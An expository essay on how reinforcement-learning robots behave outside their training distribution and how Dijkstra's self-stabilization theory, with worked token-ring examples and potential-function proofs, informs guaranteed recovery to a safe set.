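# Can a trained robot return to safe operation after leaving its training distribution? Self-stabilization and deployed reinforcement learning

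## What a trained robot loses when it leaves its training distribution

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Robotics laboratories use this method to teach machines to walk, grasp and balance, mostly in simulation, and then copy the finished program onto a real robot. The robot does well in situations like those it met in training, but a shove, a fall or a broken part can put it in a different kind of situation, where nobody has checked what it will do.

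Distributed computing, control theory and robotics each provide part of an answer to whether such a robot can return to safe operation by itself, without waiting for an engineer or simply switching off. All three answers depend on a clear account of what the robot has lost. Giving that account takes some care, because the motors, sensors and program may all be working exactly as before.

### A robot that learned to walk

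*SeRO* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-legged robot that has learned to walk but has never been upside down. At work, it collides with a person outside its field of view and rolls onto its back.

In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints, to walk. A *state* is the robot's situation at one instant. The Go1's controller receives it as 48 numbers: the speed and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the velocity the user has asked for, the position and speed of each joint, and the action just taken. (Strictly, these numbers are observations, because the true state includes things that no sensor reports, such as a crack in a leg. The difference matters later.) An *action* is a set of twelve target positions, one per joint. The *reward* is a score whose terms the designers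 write by hand. The Go1 gains points for matching the requested speed, lifting its feet and keeping a regular gait, and loses points for tilting its body, scraping a thigh or running a joint into its limit.

A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The Go1's policy is a neural network with three layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons. Training changes the network's weights so as to raise the expected value of

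$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k}$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and the discount $\gamma$, 0.99 for the Go1, makes later rewards count for less. At 50 actions a second, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The training ran 4,096 simulated robots side by side and took about three hours. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz then loaded the network onto the real robot and ran it with no further learning. A policy in that condition is *frozen*: its weights stay as training left them, whatever happens to the robot.

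The *training distribution* is the collection of states that the robot met in training, weighted by how often it met them. A state unlike any of those is *out of distribution*, or OOD, and the policy's behaviour there is untested. The boundary is vague, and *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, by Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), notes that the field has no generally agreed definition of it. For a particular robot, though, the training code may set a fairly sharp boundary through its rule for ending an attempt. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), any contact between the robot's body and the ground counts as a crash, and the simulator restarts that robot. *Quadruped Locomotion on Non-Rigid Terrain using Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a stricter rule, which ends the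 attempt with a 10-point penalty when the body pitches more than 15 degrees, sinks below 20 centimetres or touches the ground with anything but a foot. Ending attempts this way makes learning more efficient and helps keep the policy from forming poor habits early on, but it also means that the robot never lies on its back during training.

Other designers make the opposite choice and include fallen poses in training. *Stand, Walk, Navigate* (2025) drops a simulated wheeled quadruped from heights of one to two metres and keeps 100,000 of the resulting poses as starting points for learning to stand up. *Learning to Recover* (2025) drops a similar robot from 1.1 metres in a random orientation, then runs each attempt for the full four seconds, however badly it goes. Fallen poses are therefore within the training distribution for both robots. Whether being upside down is out of distribution for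 a robot depends on how it was trained.

### Why the policy acts anyway

When the robot in the running example lands on its back, the gravity reading changes sign and the joint readings take on unusual values. The network still multiplies and adds its 48 inputs as usual and outputs twelve joint targets. A network of this kind has no output that means "no answer" unless someone built one in.

Nothing in training has made those twelve targets sensible. The reason is visible in a formula from Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, which underlies a large family of training methods, including (with modifications) the one that trained the Go1:

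$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi(s,a)}{\partial \theta}\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The left side gives the direction to move the weights $\theta$ to improve performance $\rho$. On the right, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and $d^{\pi}(s)$ measures how often the policy visits $s$. If the robot never reaches a state, $d^{\pi}(s)$ is zero and so is that state's term, which means that the actions the policy would take there, good or disastrous, don't affect the gradient. Training still changes the policy's output for upside-down states, because the same weights are used in every state, but these changes are a by-product of learning to walk better, though the output could still be right by luck.

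Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that, as inputs grew less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards a constant answer, often close to the best guess a model could make without seeing its input. The signals inside the network shrink on unfamiliar inputs, so the fixed terms added at each layer dominate the result. The Go1's actions are offsets from a standing pose, so a walking policy that drifted this way might hold some fixed stance with its feet in the air, though this is a guess. Kang and colleagues tested no robots and found exceptions even among their own models, and their hypothesis concerns inputs such as images, which contain far more numbers than the 48 the Go1's policy receives. A policy trained on reward also has no set of correct answers to average into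 a best guess.

Kang and colleagues showed that a designer can use this drift. If a classifier may abstain, and training penalizes wrong answers much more than abstaining, its constant answer is to abstain, and it tends to do so on strange inputs. Robots rarely have an equivalent to abstaining. As Sinha and colleagues put it, "A robot must always choose an action to take". Holding still is also an action, and it is probably a good one on a lawn but not on a railway crossing.

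VnExpress's *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* describes a Unitree H1, a 47-kilogram humanoid, flailing wildly in the hands of developers who were building remote-controlled fighting robots. One of them, Cix Liv, later blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". According to an OECD incident entry that seems to concern the same event, *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), the crane holding the robot collapsed and technicians narrowly escaped injury, though the entry's summary is AI-generated. The diagnosis rests on Liv's word, but it fits the way these controllers work. Each action alters the next input, and on the Go1 the previous action directly supplies twelve of the 48 numbers in the input, so one odd action can produce an odder input and then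 another odd action. In simulation, trained agents that Kim and colleagues placed upside down or flat on the floor also lost most or all of their usual reward.

So the robot on its back still has its policy, unaltered. It has lost the evidence that the policy's actions work.

### Unfamiliar and unsafe

Safety has to be defined separately, so a robot can leave its training distribution without being in danger or dangerous. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) separates the problem into a model of how the robot moves, a cost function that expresses the task, and constraints that express safety. The constraints include a set of safe operating states, such as the lane for a self-driving car. This *safe set* contains the states in which the safety requirement holds. An engineer has to write the requirement down, because training does not produce it. For the walking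 robot, the requirement might be no hard contact with a person, no joint past its limit, and no drop from a height.

Penalties in the reward are a much weaker safeguard. Brunke and colleagues rank safety guarantees by strength, from constraints that always hold, through constraints that hold with a stated probability, to training that only encourages the robot to respect constraints. The Go1's penalties are in the weakest category. The penalty for running a joint into its limit has a weight of 100, compared with 5 for tilting the body, but the policy will still incur it wherever the expected reward for doing so is larger.

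Familiarity depends on the training and safety on the requirement, and all four combinations occur.

| | Safety requirement holds | Safety requirement broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar state** | Walking across a flat floor at the requested speed | Walking across the same floor at the same speed and into a toddler |
| **Unfamiliar state** | Lying upside down on a lawn with nobody near | Lying upside down with a kicking leg against someone's hand |

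The robot on the lawn breaks none of the three requirements. Some robots can even operate upside down. In *Around the World*, Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) trained one policy for MiNI-Q, a 270-gram quadruped whose legs turn through full circles. It follows a requested speed with a typical error of 0.037 metres per second upright and 0.050 inverted. The method depends on joints that can reach the mirrored pose, so a robot with ordinary joint limits could not use it. Sinha and colleagues make a similar point about perception. A delivery drone that fails to recognise a distant bird of an unknown breed will probably be unharmed, but one that misses a nearby tree may crash.

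People overlook that a situation can be both familiar to a policy and unsafe. The 48 numbers the Go1's policy receives contain nothing about other people, so a clear corridor and a corridor with a toddler in it can give it identical inputs, and both look like ordinary training conditions. Falls are familiar too. Every simulated robot that crashed in Rudin and colleagues' training went through the last moments of a fall before being reset, so the policy has seen those moments many times and has often failed in them. MiNI-Q was trained at length on simulated drops in every orientation from up to half a metre, but the real robot resumed walking in only 24 of 30 drop trials. Differences between simulation and reality may account for part of the gap. Such failures hardly matter for a 270-gram robot, but they matter much more for a heavy one on a staircase.

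*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a classifier's *scope* as the set of inputs on which it is correct, $\{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$, where $f$ is the model and $\Omega$ the true answer. Two networks trained on the same data have the same training distribution but probably different scopes. An input's resemblance to the training data is at best a proxy for what an engineer wants to know, which is whether the model is correct on that input.

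One reason to treat unfamiliar states as unsafe anyway is that a learned judgement of danger can fail exactly where the robot needs it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, using a simulated car and a learned model that predicts where the car will go. The training data left out any entry into one of the two forbidden zones. When they had the model predict a drive into that zone, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe spot, so a safety check built on such predictions would have allowed the drive. As a precaution, they count every highly uncertain prediction as a failure, alongside the known failures. This also rules out unfamiliar states that would have done no harm, such as the lawn.

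Another reason for the precaution is that the safe set describes a single instant. The robot on the lawn is safe now, but the frozen policy is still sending joint targets, so the robot may not be safe a second later, when its owner bends down to pick it up.

### What a return to familiar states repairs

Suppose the robot does get back on its feet. Whether its old reliability comes back too depends on what took it away. Write

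$$V(s, P, \pi)$$

for the probability that the robot stays inside the safe set for, say, the next minute. Here $s$ is the state it starts in, $P$ stands for the way the world and the robot's body respond to actions, and $\pi$ is the policy. Whatever training and testing showed about safety, they showed for familiar values of $s$, with one particular range of $P$ and one particular $\pi$. An accident can change any of the three.

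**The state has changed.** A push changes only $s$. Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A robot that has fallen over, got up and returned to $s$ therefore has the same $V$ as one that never left $s$, and it needs no further repair. While it is on the floor, the robot lacks a way to return to $s$, and from some states, called dead ends, no way back exists.

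Dowdy and Chagas Vaz kicked their Go1 three times, harder each time, and it stumbled but never fell. This is good evidence that the policy handles shoves, but weak evidence about unfamiliar states. During training, the simulator had shoved the robots every 10 to 15 seconds, giving them sudden velocities of up to one metre per second, so the kicked robot may never have left its training distribution.

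Returning to the training distribution restores only the policy's earlier behavior. If the policy used to walk into toddlers, it will do so again once the robot is upright. The policy may also perform poorly just after the return, because training weights some states more heavily than others, and a good average can include poor results in rarely visited states. A robot that has just stood up is tilted and swaying, and training may have included few such states. Recovery should therefore target only the familiar states in which $V$ was high.

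**The world or the body has changed permanently.** $P$ is now different, and $V$ may have changed for every state. Sinha and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In a *covariate shift*, which roughly matches the previous case, the inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same, as when a drone trained by day flies at night. In a *concept shift*, which roughly matches this case, the right response to a given input changes, as when a drone's slowly wearing motors make a learned model of its flight dangerously wrong.

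A Go1 with a cracked shin can stand level on a flat floor and produce the same 48 readings as an undamaged one. Those readings would place it back in its training distribution, even though its next step may break the leg.

Training can prepare a robot for some of this by varying the world as well as the robot's state. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz varied foot friction between 0.4 and 1.1 and the mass of the robot's parts between 0.8 and 1.3 times normal. A new floor with a friction of 0.7 is therefore within the training distribution, but wet ice, at around 0.1, is outside it. The robot can't restore the old floor by changing its posture, so the remedy has to change the policy or the hardware. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) changes the policy by adding a description of the robot's body to its inputs, including joint axes, torque limits and trunk mass. A second network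 predicts those values. Of four designs for that network, one with a memory of earlier readings had the lowest error, at 0.0202, compared with 0.0253 for the simplest. If the prediction is right, a changed body is a familiar kind of input to the policy, but only within the range of bodies that training covered.

**The policy has changed.** A robot that keeps learning after the accident alters $\pi$. Kim and colleagues, who retrain fallen agents, warn that an agent can forget its original task while it learns to get up. The formula from Sutton and colleagues shows how. While the robot lies on its back, $d^{\pi}(s)$ is zero for every walking state, so nothing in the update preserves the walking behaviour, and the shared weights change to fit the states the robot visits on the floor. The robot may then stand up into a familiar state with a policy that nobody has tested there. Kim and colleagues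 keep a fixed copy of the original policy to compare against during retraining. Reloading such a copy would fully restore the old $V$, provided the body is undamaged, but would discard whatever the robot had learned about getting up.

One bad fall can cause all three. The robot rolls over, cracks a shin, and then retrains itself while lying on the floor with the cracked leg. Turning it upright corrects the roll. Reloading the old weights undoes the retraining, but those weights were trained for a robot with four undamaged legs.

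## Self-stabilization: convergence from any state, and staying there

When an accident changes only the robot's state, and not its body or policy, the only problem is how to return to safe operation. Computer scientists have studied that problem for fifty years in computer networks where the programs are intact but the memories hold wrong values. *The R(1)W(1) Communication Model for Self-Stabilizing Distributed Algorithms* (2025) defines a *transient fault* as a corruption of data, such as a lost message, a scrambled memory or a reboot. A *self-stabilizing* network recovers by itself from any finite number of such faults.

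The idea comes from *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974), a two-page paper by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He observed that the networks he knew of, once in a wrong state, "could—and usually did!—remain so forever". He declined to discuss whether fixing this would be useful or was only an intriguing puzzle. According to *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture* (2015), the subject became prominent a decade later, after a talk by Leslie Lamport, another founder of the field.

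### Privileges, the daemon and legitimate states

Dijkstra's networks consist of simple machines that can each read only their own state and their neighbours' states. A *privilege* is a condition on those states. While it is true, the machine may make a *move*, which changes its state according to a fixed rule. Several machines may hold privileges at once, so Dijkstra adds an imaginary scheduler, the *daemon*, which repeatedly picks one of them to move. The daemon represents whatever the designer can't control about the machines' relative speeds, so a proof has to hold for every order in which it might pick them.

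A global criterion then divides the states of the whole network into *legitimate* and illegitimate ones. Dijkstra sets four requirements for the legitimate states:

1. Each contains at least one privilege.
2. Every possible move from a legitimate state leads to a legitimate state.
3. Every privilege occurs in at least one legitimate state, so no machine is shut out for good.
4. Some series of moves leads from any legitimate state to any other.

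The network is self-stabilizing if, whatever its initial state and whichever privileges the daemon selects, at least one privilege is always present and the network reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves.

In Dijkstra's examples, a state is legitimate when exactly one machine holds a privilege. The privilege works like a token that lets its holder use a shared resource, such as a printer. If two machines held privileges at once, their documents could come out mixed together.

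### A ring of four machines

Four machines, numbered 0 to 3, form a ring. Each stores a whole number from 0 to $K-1$ and reads the number stored by the machine on its left. Machine 0's left-hand neighbour is machine 3.

- Machines 1, 2 and 3 hold a privilege when their number differs from their left-hand neighbour's. The move is to copy that neighbour.
- Machine 0 holds a privilege when its number equals machine 3's. The move is to add 1, going back to 0 after $K-1$.

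Let $K = 4$, and suppose that a fault leaves the numbers at (0,1,2,3). Machines 1, 2 and 3 each differ from the machine on their left, so all three hold privileges. Machine 0 holds none, because its number, 0, differs from machine 3's. The steps that follow depend on the daemon.

| Machines the daemon picks | States after each move | Privileges, from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 3 | (0,1,2,2), (0,1,1,2), (0,1,1,1) | 3, 2, 2, 1 |
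| 2, 3 | (0,1,1,3), (0,1,1,1) | 3, 2, 1 |
| 1, 2 | (0,0,2,3), (0,0,0,3) | 3, 2, 1 |
| 3, 2, 1, 3 | (0,1,2,2), (0,1,1,2), (0,0,1,2), (0,0,1,1) | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 |

In the top row, machine 3 has to move twice because it first copies a wrong value, 2, from machine 2, which then replaces that value. No order takes more than four moves from this starting state.

Once only one privilege is left, it passes from machine to machine. From (0,1,1,1), only machine 1 can move, which gives (0,0,1,1). Machine 2 moves next, then machine 3, which gives (0,0,0,0). Machine 0 then has the privilege, and its move gives (1,0,0,0) and starts another round.

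At least one machine always holds a privilege. If machines 1, 2 and 3 hold no privilege, each has the same number as the machine on its left. All four numbers are then equal, so machine 0 holds a privilege. Dijkstra built the rules around this fact, as he explained in an earlier note, *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (1973).

The note also explains why one machine has to follow a different rule. Suppose all four machines were identical and started at (0,1,0,1), so that the two halves of the ring matched. The daemon could pick machine 0 and then machine 2, which would read the same numbers and make the same move. The halves would match again after every such pair of moves, so any privilege in one half would be matched by one in the other, and the ring could never settle into having just one privilege.

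### Convergence and closure

Later authors split Dijkstra's definition into two conditions. In the notation of *Efficient Heuristics and Machine Learning Approach for Fault Characterization in Distributed Self-Stabilizing Programs* (2026), $S$ is the set of all states, $I$ is the set of legitimate states, and $\delta$ is the set of possible steps from one state to the next.

- **Convergence:** from every $s \in S$, every run of the program reaches a state in $I$ after finitely many steps.
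- **Closure:** if $s \in I$ and $(s, s') \in \delta$, then $s' \in I$.

Dijkstra listed closure as a requirement for legitimate states (number 2 above) and used convergence to define self-stabilization. Arora and Gouda (1993), in *Closure and convergence*, used both properties to define fault tolerance in general. Under their definition, faults may push a system out of its legitimate states, but it stays within some larger set while faults continue and returns to the legitimate states once they stop. If the larger set contains every state, the system is self-stabilizing.

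A ring can have closure without convergence. Keep the four machines but let $K = 2$, so that each stores 0 or 1. *Dijkstra's stabilizing token ring algorithm* (2015), a blog post by a university teacher of the subject, gives the following run, in which the daemon picks machines 3, 2, 1, 0 and then the same four again:

(1,0,1,0) → (1,0,1,1) → (1,0,0,1) → (1,1,0,1) → (0,1,0,1) → (0,1,0,0) → (0,1,1,0) → (0,0,1,0) → (1,0,1,0)

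Each of these states has three privileges, and the last state is the same as the first, so the ring can repeat this loop forever without getting down to one privilege. Closure still holds. A move ends the mover's own privilege and can affect only the machine on its right, so the number of privileges never rises, and a two-state ring that starts with one privilege keeps exactly one.

The problem is that there are too few numbers. Dijkstra noted that, with a daemon that picks one machine at a time, $K$ can be one less than the number of machines, so four machines need at least three numbers. Dolev and Herman (2001), in *Dijkstra's Self-Stabilizing Algorithm in Unsupportive Environments*, showed that two less is too few, using an example of five machines with three numbers. From (0,0,2,1,0), five moves lead to (1,1,0,2,1), which is the same pattern with 1 added to each number modulo 3, so the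 daemon can repeat the sequence of moves indefinitely.

Convergence without closure is easy to construct. A system that cycles through three states, only one of them legitimate, always reaches the legitimate state and leaves it on the next step. Dolev and Herman studied a more realistic case, in which a machine sometimes misreads its neighbour. With three machines, two numbers and a daemon that picks machines at random, a misreading can turn one privilege into three at any time, so closure is impossible. The ring never stays in legitimate states permanently, but it keeps returning to them. If each reading is right three times in four, the ring spends 90 per cent of its time in legitimate states over the long run.

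### A quantity that has to fall

Four runs from one starting state prove little about the other 255 states of the ring. To prove convergence from every state without tracing the runs, researchers usually find a quantity that can't go below zero and that every move reduces by at least 1 until the system is legitimate. The system must then become legitimate in a finite number of moves.

The number of privileges might seem the obvious candidate. It never rises, but the two-state loop shows that it can stay at three forever, so the proof needs something finer. The lecture notes *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) use

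$$\Phi = n\,g + \sum_{i=0}^{n-2} (n-1-i)\,u_i$$

where $n$ is the number of machines. The term $u_i$ is 1 if machines $i$ and $i+1$ store different numbers and 0 if they agree. Disagreements count for more the further left they are. To define $g$, choose a number $c$ that no machine stores at the start. Then $g$ is how many times machine 0 has to add 1 before it reaches $c$.

The notes give each machine $n+1$ possible numbers so that a missing number always exists. With $K = 4$, the state (0,1,2,3) uses all four numbers, but the first machine to move replaces its number, and its old number becomes $c$. In the top run of the table, machine 0 never moves, so $g$ stays constant once $c$ exists. The sum falls from $3+2+1 = 6$ to 5, then 4, then 3.

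It falls with every copying move. When machine $i$ copies its neighbour, the disagreement on its left, worth $n-i$, either disappears or moves to its right, where it is worth only $n-i-1$.

Machine 0's move, by contrast, can create a disagreement with machine 1, which adds $n-1$ to $\Phi$. But the same move brings machine 0 one step closer to $c$, which subtracts $n$, so $\Phi$ still falls. For example, in the state (0,0,1,0) with $c = 2$, $g$ is 2 and the disagreements add 3, so $\Phi = 8 + 3 = 11$. After machine 0 moves, the state is (1,0,1,0) and $\Phi = 4 + 6 = 10$.

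In the remaining case, machine 0 already stores $c$ and moves past it, so $g$ jumps up again. Machine 0 can do this only if machine 3 also stores $c$. Since $c$ was missing at the start, it must have entered the ring at machine 0 and spread rightwards by copying. Once it reaches machine 3, every machine stores it, so the ring is already legitimate.

With four machines and $K = 4$, $\Phi$ is at most $12 + 6 = 18$. The ring therefore becomes legitimate within 18 moves from any starting state, whatever order of moves the daemon selects. For larger rings, the bound grows roughly with the square of the number of machines.

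### Repair without error detection

Dijkstra's rules do not check for faults. Machine 1 reads a 0 on its left and a 1 in its own memory both in state (0,1,2,3), which has three privileges, and in state (0,1,1,1), which has one, so it makes the same move in both. The moves that pass a single privilege around a healthy ring also remove surplus privileges, so the ring recovers without a separate repair mode or a signal to start one.

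Detection would also have been hard to add, since no machine can read enough of the ring to count the privileges. A stored flag meaning "all is well" would not help because, as *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* points out, the fault may have set the flag. A fault could also falsely record that the work is done, so a self-stabilizing program can never stop comparing numbers.

Most programs don't repair themselves just by running. The same notes describe a common method for organising a network into a tree, in which each machine adopts the lowest identity number it has received as the root and records its distance from that root. This works from a clean start, but if a fault writes into one machine's memory a number lower than any real machine's, the others adopt this "ghost root" and their recorded distances to it grow without limit. The fix is to give the machines an upper bound on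 how far apart any two of them can be. A root that appears to be further away than the bound can't exist, so machines discard it. Later designers often also added explicit checks between neighbours, with a reset when a check fails.

### Weaker guarantees

The word "every" in the definition of convergence is a heavy burden on the designer. Gouda (2001), in *The Theory of Weak Stabilization*, replaced it with "some". A *weakly stabilizing* system has, from each state, at least one run that reaches a legitimate state, though other runs may never do so. (The difference is easy to lose. The 2026 definition quoted above covers every run in its wording, but the formula printed with it requires only one.)

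The two-state ring is an example. If the daemon picks machine 1 instead of machine 3 at (1,0,1,0) in the loop above, the result is (1,1,1,0), which has one privilege. Every illegitimate state of that ring is one move away from a legitimate one. *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization* (Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita, 2007) describes the scheduler as an adversary in self-stabilization and a friend in weak stabilization.

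A real scheduler probably works neither for nor against convergence, and that may be good enough. If the daemon picks at random among the privileges in the two-state ring, two of the three choices end the loop, so the loop lasts 1.5 moves on average. Devismes and colleagues proved that under a scheduler with this kind of randomness, weakly stabilizing programs can in general become *probabilistically* self-stabilizing, meaning they reach a legitimate state with probability 1. Gouda proved a related result without probabilities: a weakly stabilizing system with finitely many states stabilizes if its execution is strongly fair, so that a move which keeps becoming available from the same state eventually happens. Giving each machine regular turns isn't enough, because the daemon that keeps the ring in the loop already gives every machine two moves in every eight.

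The machines can supply the randomness themselves. In an algorithm by Ted Herman, identical machines form a ring with an odd number of tokens. At each step, every machine with a token tosses a coin to decide whether to keep it or pass it on. Tokens that meet cancel in pairs, so at least one always remains. *On Stabilization in Herman's Algorithm* (2011) explains that the coin tosses break the symmetry that, in Dijkstra's argument, prevents identical machines from stabilizing, and that the ring stabilizes with probability 1. *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture* shows that the expected time to stabilize is at most $\frac{4}{27}N^2$ steps for $N$ machines, or about 21 steps for a ring of 12. The worst start has three evenly spaced tokens, even though starts with more tokens need more collisions. This proof also relies on a well-chosen quantity, called a Lyapunov function as in control theory.

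### What may happen before the last fault and after it

Self-stabilization places no limit on what a system does while it converges. In (0,1,2,3), three machines are entitled to use the printer at once, and since none of them can detect the problem, all three may print. This would only mix up documents, but the definition also allows the same failure at a railway junction, where trains could collide. If even one lapse is unacceptable, the designer has to hide the fault from users or stop the system safely.

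A stronger variant of self-stabilization gives limited protection during convergence. *Superstabilizing Protocols for Dynamic Distributed Systems* (1997) defines a protocol as *superstabilizing* if it is self-stabilizing and also maintains a *passage predicate*, a weaker safety condition, while it adjusts to a change in the network such as the loss of one link. This protection covers only the changes the designer has provided for. After arbitrary memory corruption, the protocol guarantees only that the system will eventually converge.

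*Local Distributed Computation under Crash Failures* (2026) states that guarantee as a requirement to reach a valid configuration in finite time "after the last fault", so it doesn't cover a permanent fault such as a robot's cracked shin. Suppose machine 2 in the four-machine ring jams with the number 2 in its memory. The others carry on until they reach a state such as (0,0,2,2), where only machine 2 holds a privilege. It can't move, so the ring stops, even though the state is legitimate by a simple count of privileges. *Strict stabilization*, a variant that allows for permanently faulty machines, guarantees correct behaviour only at machines far enough away from them.

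Recovery speed also matters, because temporary faults can arrive faster than the system recovers. *Early-Stabilizing Counting* (2026) considers $n$ machines that keep a shared count and can tolerate just under a third of their number being faulty at once. In each round, every machine has a $9/n$ chance of a transient fault, so about nine fail per round. If they took $n/3$ rounds to rejoin, the number out of step would exceed the limit. But if each rejoins quickly, few are out of step at any moment, and the machines very probably maintain the count for a number of rounds exponential in $n$.

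A system made of several self-stabilizing parts may not converge even after the disturbance has ended. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that handles 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. A second program resends any request that isn't answered within four steps. On its own, the server clears any backlog as long as fewer than 35 requests arrive per step, and the second program clears its list of unanswered requests as long as answers come back faster than new requests arrive. A long enough surge breaks both conditions. The server then spends its time on repeats of requests it has already answered, the unanswered ones time out, and each timeout triggers another repeat. The overload continues after demand returns to 30 because each part now keeps disturbing the other. Serving original requests before repeats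 is enough to break the cycle.

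## The self-stabilization approach to a deployed robot

In *Safe Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Robot Using Self Stabilization* (preprint 2021, journal publication 2022), Sreenivas and Rao apply Dijkstra's idea to robots trained by reinforcement learning. They observe that a program trained on a video game later plays in the same states it trained in, but that nobody can guarantee this for an industrial robot or a self-driving car. An unforeseen disturbance may push such a robot into a state where it has never learned how to move towards its goal. They add that most earlier work on safety in reinforcement learning concerns the training phase, while theirs concerns a robot that has already learned to operate within a safe space.

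Sreenivas and Rao define a condition on the robot's states and actions that guarantees the robot returns to safety by itself. They also propose a strategy and a design for returning within a finite number of steps, and report much better performance than a standard reinforcement learning model. This summary is based on the paper's abstract, which does not give the exact condition, the test environment or any numbers.

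A guaranteed return in finitely many steps is convergence. The abstract does not mention closure, so the guarantee it describes might still allow the robot to leave again. The number of steps, though finite, may also have no limit that anyone can state in advance. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* gives an example in which machines synchronize by counting pulses. Each machine raises its count to one more than the lowest count among its neighbours and never lowers it. The rule is self-stabilizing, but if a fault sets one machine's count to a million, the others have to count up to about a million before they agree with it, and a larger error takes longer to correct.

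*Self-Stabilizing Robots in Highly Dynamic Environments* (2016) had already applied self-stabilization to teams of robots that move around a network of places whose connections appear and disappear. The robots must keep visiting every place forever, and a self-stabilizing team resumes this task in finite time from any initial arrangement. They follow an algorithm that people designed to work from every state, including incorrect ones. Sreenivas and Rao's robot follows a trained policy that was not designed this way, so it needs another source for the actions that return it to safe operation.

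The reported improvement is hard to interpret without the details, since a policy with no means of recovery is easy to outperform in a test that pushes it out of its training states. In *CRRL* (2026), for example, driving policies trained by a standard method without a means of recovery spent between 26 and 67 per cent of their time stalled, depending on the traffic scenario. Adding hand-written recovery rules and a new training method based on a causal model of traffic raised the reward by 74 to 91 per cent in the complex scenarios. The recovery rules explain only part of that gain, because the new training also helped when both policies had the same rules. A similar test of Sreenivas and Rao's strategy would compare it with a cruder recovery method.

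### A condition that would be enough

A condition reconstructed from general theory would do what the abstract describes, but Sreenivas and Rao's own condition may differ.

Give every state $s$ of the robot a whole number $V(s)$, which is zero if $s$ is in the safe set and at least 1 if it isn't. (This $V$ depends on the state alone and has nothing to do with $V(s, P, \pi)$, the probability of staying safe.) Now suppose that in every state outside the safe set the robot knows an action $a$ such that

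$$V(s') \le V(s) - 1$$

for every state $s'$ that $a$ can lead to. A robot that always takes such an action gets back in at most $V(s)$ steps. After $k$ steps outside the safe set, $V$ has fallen by at least $k$, and it can't go below zero.

The proof for Dijkstra's ring works the same way, except that the daemon picks the move, so every possible move has to lower the quantity $\Phi$. The robot picks its own action, so it needs only one action in each state that lowers $V$. That action has to lower $V$ however friction, wind and play in the joints affect the outcome.

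Straight-line distance, the obvious candidate for $V$, can rise even when the robot is on its way back to the safe set. Suppose the robot has rolled behind a wall, one metre from the safe set, and the only door is four metres away. Its first steps towards the door increase its straight-line distance from the safe set. The number of steps left on the route through the door falls by one each time, so this count satisfies the condition. *Deterministic Self-Stabilizing BFS Construction in Constant Space* (2025) uses a similar count, the number of steps left before each machine can join, to prove that a network organises itself into a tree.

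The number of steps remaining can serve as $V$ whenever any function can. Let $V(s)$ be the smallest number of steps within which the robot can be sure of getting back from $s$. After the first action of the best plan, at most $V(s) - 1$ steps remain, whatever the outcome. So a suitable $V$ exists exactly when the robot is guaranteed to return within a bounded number of steps from every state outside the safe set. The condition therefore doesn't make any more robots recoverable, but it makes recoverability easier to check, because an engineer with a candidate $V$ can examine one state and one step at a time, without tracing whole routes. Kötzing and Krejca (2018), in *First-Hitting Times Under Additive Drift*, describe theorems of this family as turning local information into global information.

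A single dead end breaks the condition. If the robot can't climb stairs, $V$ has no finite value at the foot of a staircase. Most robots probably can't meet Dijkstra's requirement of recovery "from any state", so a realistic version of the condition covers only a region of recoverable states that the robot never leaves on its way back. It also matters that $V$ is a whole number, because a robot that halved its distance at each step would keep getting closer but never arrive. Guarantees for continuous states therefore have to specify a minimum decrease per step.

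Outside the safe set, a frozen walking policy will pick the right action only by luck. The robot therefore needs two rules, the trained policy where $V$ is zero and a recovery rule everywhere else. Unlike Dijkstra's ring, which recovers without detecting faults, a robot with two rules must detect which side of the boundary it is on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a similar pair of rules but switches earlier, while the robot is still safe. Its backup controller takes over when one more action from the learned policy would make a safe return too unlikely.

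### Five cells outside the safe set

Suppose a robot is in a corridor divided into cells, five cells from the safe set at one end. Let $V$ be its distance from the safe set in cells. If every step towards the safe set succeeds, $V$ falls by one each time and the robot returns in exactly five steps.

Now make the floor slippery. Each attempted step takes the robot one cell closer with probability 0.8 and one cell further away with probability 0.2. The condition no longer holds, because $V$ may rise after any step, and no number of steps guarantees a return. But $V$ still falls on average, by $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ per step. Kötzing and Krejca show that if the expected progress per step is always exactly $\delta$, the expected time to cover a distance $X_0$ is $X_0/\delta$. For the corridor that gives

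$$\frac{5}{0.6} \approx 8.3 \text{ steps.}$$

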